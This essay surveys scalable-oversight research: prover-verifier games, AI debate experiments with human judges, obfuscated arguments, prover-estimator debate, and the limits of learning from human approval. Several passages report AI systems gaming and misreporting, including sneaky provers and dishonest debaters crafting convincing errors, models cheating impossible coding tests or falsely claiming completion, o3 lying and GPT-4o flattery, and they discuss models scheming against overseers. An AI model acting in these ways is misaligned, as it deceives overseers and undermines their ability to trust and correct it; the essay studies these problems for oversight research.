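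In training, a helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, will accept, while a "sneaky" prover tries to write incorrect solutions that the verifier will accept. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As it improves, the helpful prover has an incentive to write solutions in which any error would be easy to see.

In this game, the sneaky prover deliberately looks for convincing errors, and the verifier can learn from each one. Ordinary training on approval also rewards convincing errors, though unintentionally, and nobody corrects the judge afterwards. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two simple tests lacked the game's incentive to be clear, and its incorrect programs became harder to read.

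The method needs ground truth during training, because developers must know which solutions are wrong before they can reward the sneaky prover for writing them. So it can't be used directly on questions that nobody can settle. Developers have to hope that a model that learns to explain itself clearly on problems with known answers will also do so on other problems. The verifier is itself a small model, and an explanation it can check may still mislead a person.

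*FindTheFlaws* also raises the question of why people might find the helpful prover's solutions less legible as problems get harder. The subject may just be difficult, or the prover may have begun to rely on specious arguments. Accuracy figures alone would not distinguish these explanations, but notes on the actual errors could.

### How debate is supposed to work

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. A single model arguing for an answer isn't penalized for an error that the judge misses, but in a debate the opponent can win by pointing the error out. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

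The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow it down to one small disagreement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a piece of software:

1. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
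2. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The second disputes one step, where the code calls a library (a collection of ready-made functions).
4. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the software uses a different version.

The judge now only has to check which version the software uses. If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, about 20 rounds narrow a million steps to one. The 2018 paper proved that debate can let a judge with limited time settle questions far too complex for her to work through herself. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later turned out to matter a great deal.

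### Experiments with human judges

The best-known tests of debate with human judges use QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories used in earlier experiments. The judge sees a question and two possible answers but cannot read the story. The debaters can read it and may show her short quotations that the software has checked. She therefore knows less than they do, much as a rater might know less than a future AI system.

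*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for AI systems that might one day argue as well as people do. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and 12 of them were students on New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge estimated how likely each answer was to be correct and decided whether to continue the debate.

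Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the expert tries to convince a judge who can't check the answer, and there is no opponent to correct the expert.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar comparison with language models as the debaters. For each argument, the model generated 16 versions and used the one that another model judged most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with other judges and giving good explanations. The researchers did not use the correct answers to select judges, since developers overseeing a more capable system might not have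 those answers.

The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer in the two studies.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the study by Michael and colleagues | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, in the same study | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, in the study by Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |

Debate did clearly better in the first and third rows, although the p-value for the first was only 0.04. In the second row the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at debating, or at deceiving as a consultant. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges without help from any model answered 60% of questions correctly.

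High accuracy did not mean that judges knew when to be confident. Michael and colleagues scored them by

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times they chose to continue)

so a judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who always says 84%, and is right 84% of the time, averages about −0.63 before the small deduction for length. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, which means that some of their confidence was misplaced. In the other three conditions, judges averaged less than −1 and would have scored better by saying 50% at the start.

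The most encouraging result concerns what happens when debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues compared debaters of different strengths, using a language model as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore favour truth or falsehood, depending on whether an opponent can reply. (This was selection from at most a few dozen drafts, with a model as the judge, so it doesn't show what prolonged training against human judges would do.)

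The judges' mistakes also give some reason to hope that debate will work better with more skilled debaters. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the mistaken verdicts on human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might have used. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts on consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would make that even harder. But dishonest debaters would improve as well, and those in the study may have missed strategies that stronger ones would find.

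Both studies made the judge's job easier than it might be in practice. Khan and colleagues point out that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Many arguments about policy or strategy have no text that settles them. The language models had also gone through RLHF, which may make them more honest than a system trying to deceive its judge.

Judges also had no reason to prefer either answer beforehand, so belief bias had little chance to affect them. Recchia and colleagues worry about cases where the judge knows, or can guess, which answer the model being examined favours. For instance, if the question is whether a capable model is trustworthy, its overseers may expect the answer to be yes before the debate starts.

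Earlier results were less favourable. Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters had little chance to reply to each other. Michael and colleagues found that a quarter of judges' mistakes in their own debates occurred when the judge stopped after a single round.

### Debate against a model that picks its own answer

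Consultancy may be too weak a baseline, because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than the models people use. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the model.

Results from human consultants show how much this could matter. Judges rejected wrong answers 60% of the time and were right 74% of the time overall, which implies that they accepted right answers about 88% of the time. If they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates with a consultant that chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise to about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate. They would score 90% by agreeing every time. Debate could still be better at exposing the consultant's mistakes, but that advantage would hardly show in overall accuracy.

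Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test where an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. They had tried something close to a one-round debate themselves. Their 192 online participants each answered four difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-3.5 that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

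The arguments made no clear difference overall. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time and the others were right 69% of the time, and neither group did better than the model alone. But those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. This finding was exploratory and needs confirmation, though Kenton and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern with language models as judges.

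That pattern would matter more for training than the overall figures suggest. If a judge catches more of a model's errors but also rejects more of its correct answers, her overall accuracy may not change, but the model earns less reward for convincing errors. A test of debate should therefore report judges' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers.

Open consultancy can also be much harder for debate to beat if developers train the consultant to convince the judge of whichever answer it picks, as in Roger's 2024 definition. Recchia and colleagues used models without this extra training. Comparing debate with a consultant trained this way would come closer to testing whether debate improves on ordinary approval.

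### Errors that neither side can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported from their work with human debaters at OpenAI that a dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and complicated that nobody could locate the error, even when both debaters knew there was one. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

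For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

Her opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but doesn't know which. If he guesses, he has a 10% chance of choosing the right range. She then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones, and he must guess again. His chance of guessing right in all of the first five rounds is 1 in 100,000, and he would need about 300 rounds to reach the factor.

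The judge has no good way to respond to this. If she sides with the debater whose argument has no identified flaw, dishonest debaters can win by obfuscating. If she accepts a general complaint that there must be an error somewhere, honest debaters will lose whenever their arguments are long. (The quick test would settle this particular example, but on harder questions the judge may have nothing like it.)

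Barnes and Christiano also found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language. A debater might use a word in one sense in an early round and in another sense later, when convenient. They proposed cross-examination, in which the opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the later argument.

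UK AISI notes that more recent experiments with people, including the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination. Cross-examination is also hard to reproduce with human debaters, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. AI debaters are easier to copy, so experiments on people may in this respect underestimate what debate could do.

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2024 that an honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than the opponent. But in the software example, the debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

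### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep that benefit without requiring anyone to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the answer is to be "yes".
2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false ones.
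3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover gains if she correctly predicts the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, and loses if she predicts it wrongly. The protocol first checks whether the estimate for a claim is consistent with the estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares the estimate with the person's verdict.

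In the earlier example of the ten ranges, the estimator doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. But he also says that exactly one of them is false, so he gives zero probability to the conclusion that all ten are true. He can therefore reject the argument without saying where it fails.

To profit from this, the prover has to find a claim whose probability is wrong in a direction she can predict. Suppose that a person could judge each claim directly. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

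0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so obfuscation earns her nothing. To do better, she would have to know more than the estimator about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can choose probabilities that she cannot reliably distinguish from the truth.

An honest prover also has to be able to win, and this requires an assumption called stability. Let ε be the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims has the wrong answer. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is never more than

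ρ × ε

Suppose 40 out of 60 studies support a drug. At least ten of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before they no longer formed a majority. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%.

A proof in 40 steps is different because it fails if any step is wrong. If each step has the same 5% chance of error, the errors could be spread so that at least one step is always wrong. The estimator could then give every step a small chance of error and reject a correct proof, and the prover would have only small errors in those estimates to expose.

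Prover-estimator debate may reject a correct argument if the argument is not stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They suggest using Lean to check mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The prover needs only one stable argument for a true answer, but for some questions it may be unable to find one.

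The guarantee also holds only if an honest prover can answer every smaller question that her argument raises. It concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. And the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor that grows eightfold with each additional claim in a round. This factor is 64 for two claims but more than a billion for ten, so the proof is practical only when the prover divides each claim into a few parts.

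The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint's definition of stability did not support the result. The three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake. UK AISI says the protocol has been tested only theoretically, and its agenda asks researchers to try it with human participants. Proving the theorem does not settle whether people can give useful probabilities for such claims, or whether models can learn to.

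### When the judge gets the simple questions wrong

A person still has to judge the last claim, however well the debaters break an argument down. If people are reliably wrong about some simple claims, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards one of them. In the bat-and-ball problem, for instance, the debater might try to end the debate by asking whether $1.10 minus $1.00 gives the price of the ball. Irving proposed a partial solution in 2025.

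He treats the human judge as an oracle, a source that the protocol can consult but whose workings it cannot inspect. A question x goes in, and an answer H(x) comes out, possibly a different one each time. He then assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which questions those are. (This ε measures the judge's errors and has nothing to do with the one in the definition of stability.)

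In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob gets an extra power. He chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. His rule must satisfy

P(R marks x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

If people are wrong on at most that fraction of questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers. An argument that works only because people make mistakes will then fail. But Bob may be dishonest and mark questions that people answer correctly. Alice can therefore win only if her argument would survive errors on any set of questions that small. Irving gives this result for debaters with unlimited computing power. He is less sure what happens when the debaters can't identify every set of questions that Bob might want to mark.

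A judge's reliability depends on whether μ describes the questions people ordinarily receive or the questions trained debaters end up asking them. Suppose that people always err in a region containing 0.5% of ordinary questions, and that debaters steer 90% of their questions into it. A judge who is 99% reliable on ordinary questions will then be wrong on at least 90% of the questions in these debates.

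If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can mark the whole region and correct every answer in it. If ε is 1% of the questions asked in debates, he can correct only a tiny part of the region, and at least 89% of the answers will still be wrong. The ordinary distribution offers far better protection in this case, but developers may not know that distribution. They can always observe the questions debaters ask, but have no reason to assume people rarely err on them.

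Bob's rule may also be too large to write down, since it has to cover every question that might come up. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the rule. Cliff decides whether to reject each person's answer, and is reset every time so that he doesn't adapt to the debate. Developers can check that he stays within his limit by asking him about a sample of ordinary questions. With a limit of 1%, he should reject at most about 10 in 1,000. However, Cliff must have worked out in advance where people are likely to go wrong, which could be very difficult.

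The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε, since many of the questions developers most want people to answer have no ground truth to check the answers against. To show with about 95% confidence that people err on fewer than 1% of questions, developers would need to know that people had answered roughly 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts plenty of time on a question. If the developers also know μ, comparing these answers with ordinary judgements gives them some information about ε. This should reveal errors that come from haste or lack of knowledge, but not errors that the experts share, which may be the most important ones for a system that knows more than they do.

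His other suggestion was to choose ε by how well the system works. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on the task they cared about, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this was not a great option, though he expected to need similar compromises for other safety settings. Developers would learn how much human error they can allow for while still getting useful work done. But if the system stops making progress at 2% and people are wrong on 3% of questions, Alice will still be able to exploit some of their errors.

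Dai also questioned whether true arguments would often survive. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and asking about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite every useful answer. Something similar could happen with a specialised subject that accounts for less than 1% of ordinary questions. With ε at 1%, Bob could overwrite everything people know about the subject, and Alice could win only with an argument that did not depend on that knowledge. A smaller ε would protect more of that knowledge but also let Bob correct fewer of people's mistakes.

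## Whether the limit is inherent

Critics, debate and automatic checks all leave some decision to a person, who has to say which debater won or whether a formal statement means what it should. The most pessimistic conclusion from the argument about approval is that this can never change, so no training that people design can avoid rewarding convincing errors. Establishing this would take both evidence that people often make mistakes and a reason why every better method must fail.

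### The regress of checks

Suppose a developer stops trusting her raters and scores programs with unit tests instead. She now relies on whatever argument convinced her that the tests cover the important cases. If a colleague reviews the tests, she relies on the colleague's judgement too. However many checks she adds, a person chooses each one, and a plausible but bad argument could influence that choice.

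Errors would be unavoidable only if some of them got past every check. The regress doesn't show this. It shows that any check could be faulty, but different checks can miss different errors, because human judgement is not one fixed standard. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues wrote a few tests of their own, while the ground truth came from a much larger set. In the experiments on long stories, judges who had not read the text were measured against people who had. The "truth" in these studies often comes from people with more time, better tools or more knowledge than the people being tested.

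In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recommend that future research take the same approach, testing oversight methods on tasks that are hard for a non-expert to judge but easy for an expert, whose verdict can serve as the ground truth.

A simple model shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that a share s of wrong answers would fool everybody, and that each check misses any other wrong answer with probability m, independently of the other checks. After k checks, the share of wrong answers that survive is

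s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

If 5% of wrong answers fool everyone who uses a given kind of check, and each check has a 50% chance of missing any other wrong answer, one check lets through about 53% of wrong answers, three let through 17% and ten let through 5.1%. More checks of the same kind can never bring the figure below 5%, but a different kind can if it catches some of the errors that fooled everyone before. For example, someone who had only read the argument for an answer to the bat-and-ball problem could add up the two prices.

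The reply therefore works for any question that some better-placed person can settle. It is much weaker when the best-placed people share a mistake, because an experiment that uses their answers as ground truth will count the mistake as correct. Nobody can measure s by asking more people who make the same mistake. The value of s could be tiny for arithmetic and large for questions at the edge of human understanding, and the regress argument gives no reason to expect either.

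### Telling mistakes from goals

Even if people can correct each other, a system that learns only from their behaviour may be unable to tell which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this. They describe a person using a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

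p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. So the behaviour alone does not rule out any goal.

A rater might approve correct answers to most problems but also approve 10 cents as the price of the ball. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for this, and all of them predict the same verdicts.

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To approve correct answers | Well, except on problems like this one |
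| To approve answers that look correct to her | Perfectly |
| To approve wrong answers | Badly, except on problems like this one |
| Nothing in particular | She gives these verdicts whatever she wants |

The proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more of her verdicts can't help. But the choice of explanation matters a great deal, because a system that accepts the explanation in the first row should give her 5 cents, and one that accepts the explanation in the second should give her 10.

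This also affects Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that a learner will infer from raters' mistakes that they reward whatever looks correct. The hypothesis that raters want correct answers but make certain predictable mistakes fits the ratings just as well.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help either. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. Given the behaviour, it takes only a few more instructions to say that she wants to do exactly what she does and always does what she wants. This explanation is therefore almost as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both her goals and her planner, as in the third row, also adds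 very little length, because it is a double negation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation would probably be longer, since it has to describe each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to separate how much she values the chocolate from the effect of the number. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

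Examining a person's reasoning might help identify their goals. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want to win his money and think she probably will, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether her reasoning relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. We would still need further assumptions to know which parts of her reasoning represented which.

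### What breaks the deadlock

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which goals people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. RLHF already makes one by using the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a rater as someone who usually prefers the better answer and sometimes makes random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a closely related assumption and think it is too strong, because people's errors are systematic. RLHF therefore avoids the problem only by assuming that systematic errors, the most troublesome kind, don't occur.

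Weaker assumptions would often be enough. A developer could assume that a person who is asked for the price of the ball wants to get it right, and that her judgment after adding up the two prices should count for more than her judgment before. Neither assumption follows from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree in those judgments, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

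People don't fully agree about what is rational, either across cultures or within them. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky gave participants an argument for one answer to a well-known puzzle about choice, and some then changed their minds about which answer was rational. If arguments can change people's standards of rationality as well as the judgements they make with them, a persuasive model might influence both.

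This problem is less serious for factual questions than the theorem might suggest. The price of the ball doesn't depend on what the rater wants, so an answer key shows which of her verdicts were mistakes. When raters judge whether a reply is harmful or kind, there may be no such key, and developers have to make more controversial assumptions. The theorem is good evidence that approval alone cannot separate what people want from what fools them, but it doesn't show that approval must fail when combined with reasonable assumptions and some outside facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair".

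### Whether more comparisons could ever help

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that the usual form of human feedback, in which a rater picks the better of two answers, discards most of the information behind her choice. She weighs accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities, whose importance depends on the situation, but the comparison preserves simple signs of quality, such as agreement with the user. Cheng concludes that "no amount of preference data can eliminate this problem", and that developers should instead ask people what is wrong with an answer. He argues that errors are separate and checkable, and that prohibiting each one permanently rules out some bad answers, so enough prohibitions should leave mostly acceptable ones.

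Cheng is right that more data from the same people working in the same conditions can't remove a bias they share. The cause is which answers those people tend to prefer, and better-informed raters, or the same raters with more time, may prefer different ones. The information lost in each comparison isn't the cause, because many comparisons together show how strongly people prefer one answer, and a reward model can learn how this depends on the request. Reward models favour a falsehood on a third of prompts, which is a serious problem, but the comparisons favoured the truth on the other two thirds.

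Asking people what is wrong with an answer still relies on human judgment. Cheng's example of a factual error is a mistake about the capital of Germany, which nearly anyone can check. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers looked for specific faults, much as Cheng recommends, and still missed many factual errors, particularly in assertive answers.

Cheng presents no new experiments. His strongest evidence is a method that penalises a model's incorrect reasoning without rewarding its correct reasoning. It does about as well as standard methods on mathematics benchmarks, but those benchmarks have answer keys. The result therefore shows that penalties can make effective use of known errors, but it doesn't show that people are better at finding errors than at comparing answers. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive preferences. This is a large exception, because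 a model could avoid every listed error by saying almost nothing.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for human oversight depends on people being able to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas. For example, comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and football fans can see who is winning without being able to play.

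Leike's most relevant example is academic review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, but they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Reviewers can also agree because they like the same superficial features, so agreement doesn't show that they were right. Still, reviewers evidently learn something about a paper in about 1% of the time it took to write.

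The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disagrees that checking something is easier in general than producing it. He points out that anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, gives a more everyday example. Wentworth suspects that many of the things he has bought for his house are worse than they need to be in ways that a buyer doesn't notice.

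Both examples have replies. A developer who asks for a program that stops can reject one she can't understand and ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof that she can follow. Noticing that a refrigerator is badly designed may be hard, but it is probably still easier than designing a better one.

That last reply defends Leike's principle but makes it less useful. Training needs raters who catch errors, and it doesn't help much if catching them is merely easier than writing the answer. If a report takes an expert 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check properly, the principle holds, but a rater who has ten minutes will still approve most of the mistakes.

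Leike acknowledges that checking work also becomes harder when the work was selected to pass the check. He notes that it is easier to write one's own signature than to tell whether someone else forged it, and that a malicious programmer could hide a flaw that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. He adds that if reviewers can't safely run a program, rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw. In a discussion of his earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter objected that choosing research because it looks promising to reviewers also selects for research that fools them. Another replied that it is unclear how serious this would be.

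A helper can make checking easier. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that if one model writes a large program and another points out a possible bug, he can confirm the bug much more easily than he could have found it. This works well for showing that a program has bugs, but it doesn't show that a program has none, because the helper might have missed one.

So there is probably no general answer. Some tasks have solutions that are easy to check, and developers can require those solutions. Whether enough important tasks are like this is an empirical question, and comparing how hard it is to check solutions with how hard it is to produce them doesn't settle it.

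### How science corrects its mistakes

People have often believed persuasive errors for a long time and then given them up. In the 19th century, most physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. The idea was natural, since sound needs air and water waves need water. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the aether and didn't find them, and in 1905 Einstein's theory of special relativity made the aether unnecessary.

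Physicists' abandonment of the aether is good evidence that people can escape a convincing mistake. But they had an experiment whose result did not depend on how attractive the aether was, and many years to absorb it. They didn't do it just by thinking harder about which arguments sounded right. A rater usually has neither a test like that nor so much time, so the history of science supports relying on human judgement combined with tests and time much more than it supports relying on approval alone.

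Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute draw a less hopeful conclusion from the same example. They observe that this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. They argue that it may fail in research on whether advanced AI systems are safe, where it matters most.

They criticise a plan to have AI systems do more and more of this research. Each generation of models would help to assess whether the next is "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The plan could go wrong even if no model is scheming at the start, because the research involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging the results. One such task is deciding what a test on a small, safe model implies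 about a larger one.

Another is combining evidence whose errors may be related. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not. She then sees ten reassuring studies, each of which had a 90% chance of being reassuring if the model is safe and a 50% chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.3%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model looks as reassuring as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, although there may be nothing wrong with any individual study.

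Human researchers make mistakes like this too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to catch:

1. Developers train models on human approval more heavily than anyone trains a human researcher, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
2. Models may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, a model might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.
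3. Copies of a model share their training, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
4. Models can produce so much research that reviewers have trouble seeing how the results depend on one another.
5. Some correct solutions might rely on arguments that people can't follow, which would leave people unable to spot errors in them.

The first reason applies the argument from approval to research, and it gets weaker if developers use rewards other than approval. The second could make mistakes either harder or easier to notice, since a strange mistake sometimes stands out more than a familiar one. Developers could limit the problem of volume by accepting less research than models can produce, though competition might discourage them. The fifth comes closest to a limit in principle, but it holds only if people cannot understand any adequate solution, and nobody knows whether that is true.

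Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from April 2026 as current evidence. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can misreport their work, but Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that later errors will be harder to catch, mainly by inference from the five reasons.

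### Whether safety research can learn from failure

In most fields, a mistake that reviewers miss shows up later, when an experiment fails or a product breaks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research lacks safe feedback of this kind. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error, and the harm could be irreversible. They conclude that models must do these hard-to-judge tasks reliably the first time.

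Most of the arguments on the other side were not written as replies to them. In his 2022 essay, Leike gives more weight to repeated small improvements, which need only a system that works a little and a measure that is good enough for now. He expected models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point, but thought the measures could be useful before then. One contributor to *Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, expects models to improve gradually enough for developers to learn from each generation and correct what they find, but warns that this could fail if AI systems start improving themselves. The talk *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* emphasises that some parts of safety research seem easier to evaluate than others, so people might be able to hand those parts over to AI sooner.

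Leike returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), though he writes in the subtitle that it "increasingly looks solvable". He recalls that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had worrying habits. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited flaws in test cases, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. People noticed these faults without a catastrophe, much as OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery, so safety researchers have at least some chances to learn from failure.

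But those are the faults that people noticed. If developers keep adjusting a model until they see no more bad behaviour, it will look safe whether they have removed all the faults or only the visible ones. Small, visible failures are useful practice if the serious ones have similar causes, but could mislead developers if they don't. Bowkis and colleagues may therefore overstate the general lack of feedback but be right that it is lacking for the most dangerous mistakes.

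They think that training directly on human feedback is insufficient for these tasks, and that selecting better judges or giving them better tools probably won't be enough either, but they don't claim that the problem is unsolvable. As alternatives, they consider training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, and breaking hard tasks into parts that people can judge. They think both have unsolved problems, including how to recombine judgements whose errors are related. They also suggest testing models on research problems that scientists solved too recently for the models to have learned the answers. This would safely provide some of the missing feedback, but only for questions that people have settled.

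### Turning the argument on itself

The claim that people accept unsound arguments itself rests on a plausible argument. If plausible arguments easily mislead people, this one may have misled them too.

The extreme form of the claim, that people can never detect unsound reasoning, is self-defeating, because nobody could then have shown that people accept it. Evans, Barston and Pollard had to know which syllogisms were invalid to report that people accepted invalid ones. Anyone who calls 10 cents a tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem must know that it is wrong. Measuring a false positive rate also requires someone to have found the right answers.

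The objection doesn't apply to the more modest claim that people err in predictable directions in particular circumstances. A psychologist can, without contradiction, prove that an argument is invalid and then find that most people accept it when they have little time, or even accept a similar argument herself on another day. The argument from approval depends only on this modest claim, because training can amplify an error that raters choose only slightly more often than the truth.

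The objection also has little bearing on errors that nobody has discovered. Psychologists can study only the mistakes that someone has identified, so their evidence shows that people can detect many errors but not what share of all errors they detect. Some errors could remain hidden from everybody. A person can consistently believe this without being able to give an example, but the lack of examples makes it very hard to test.

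Research on misleading models has itself contained a persuasive error. The story task in Wen and colleagues' experiment seemed to show what ordinary RLHF does. More than a year passed before Chandna and colleagues reported the flaw, which they found by running the code.
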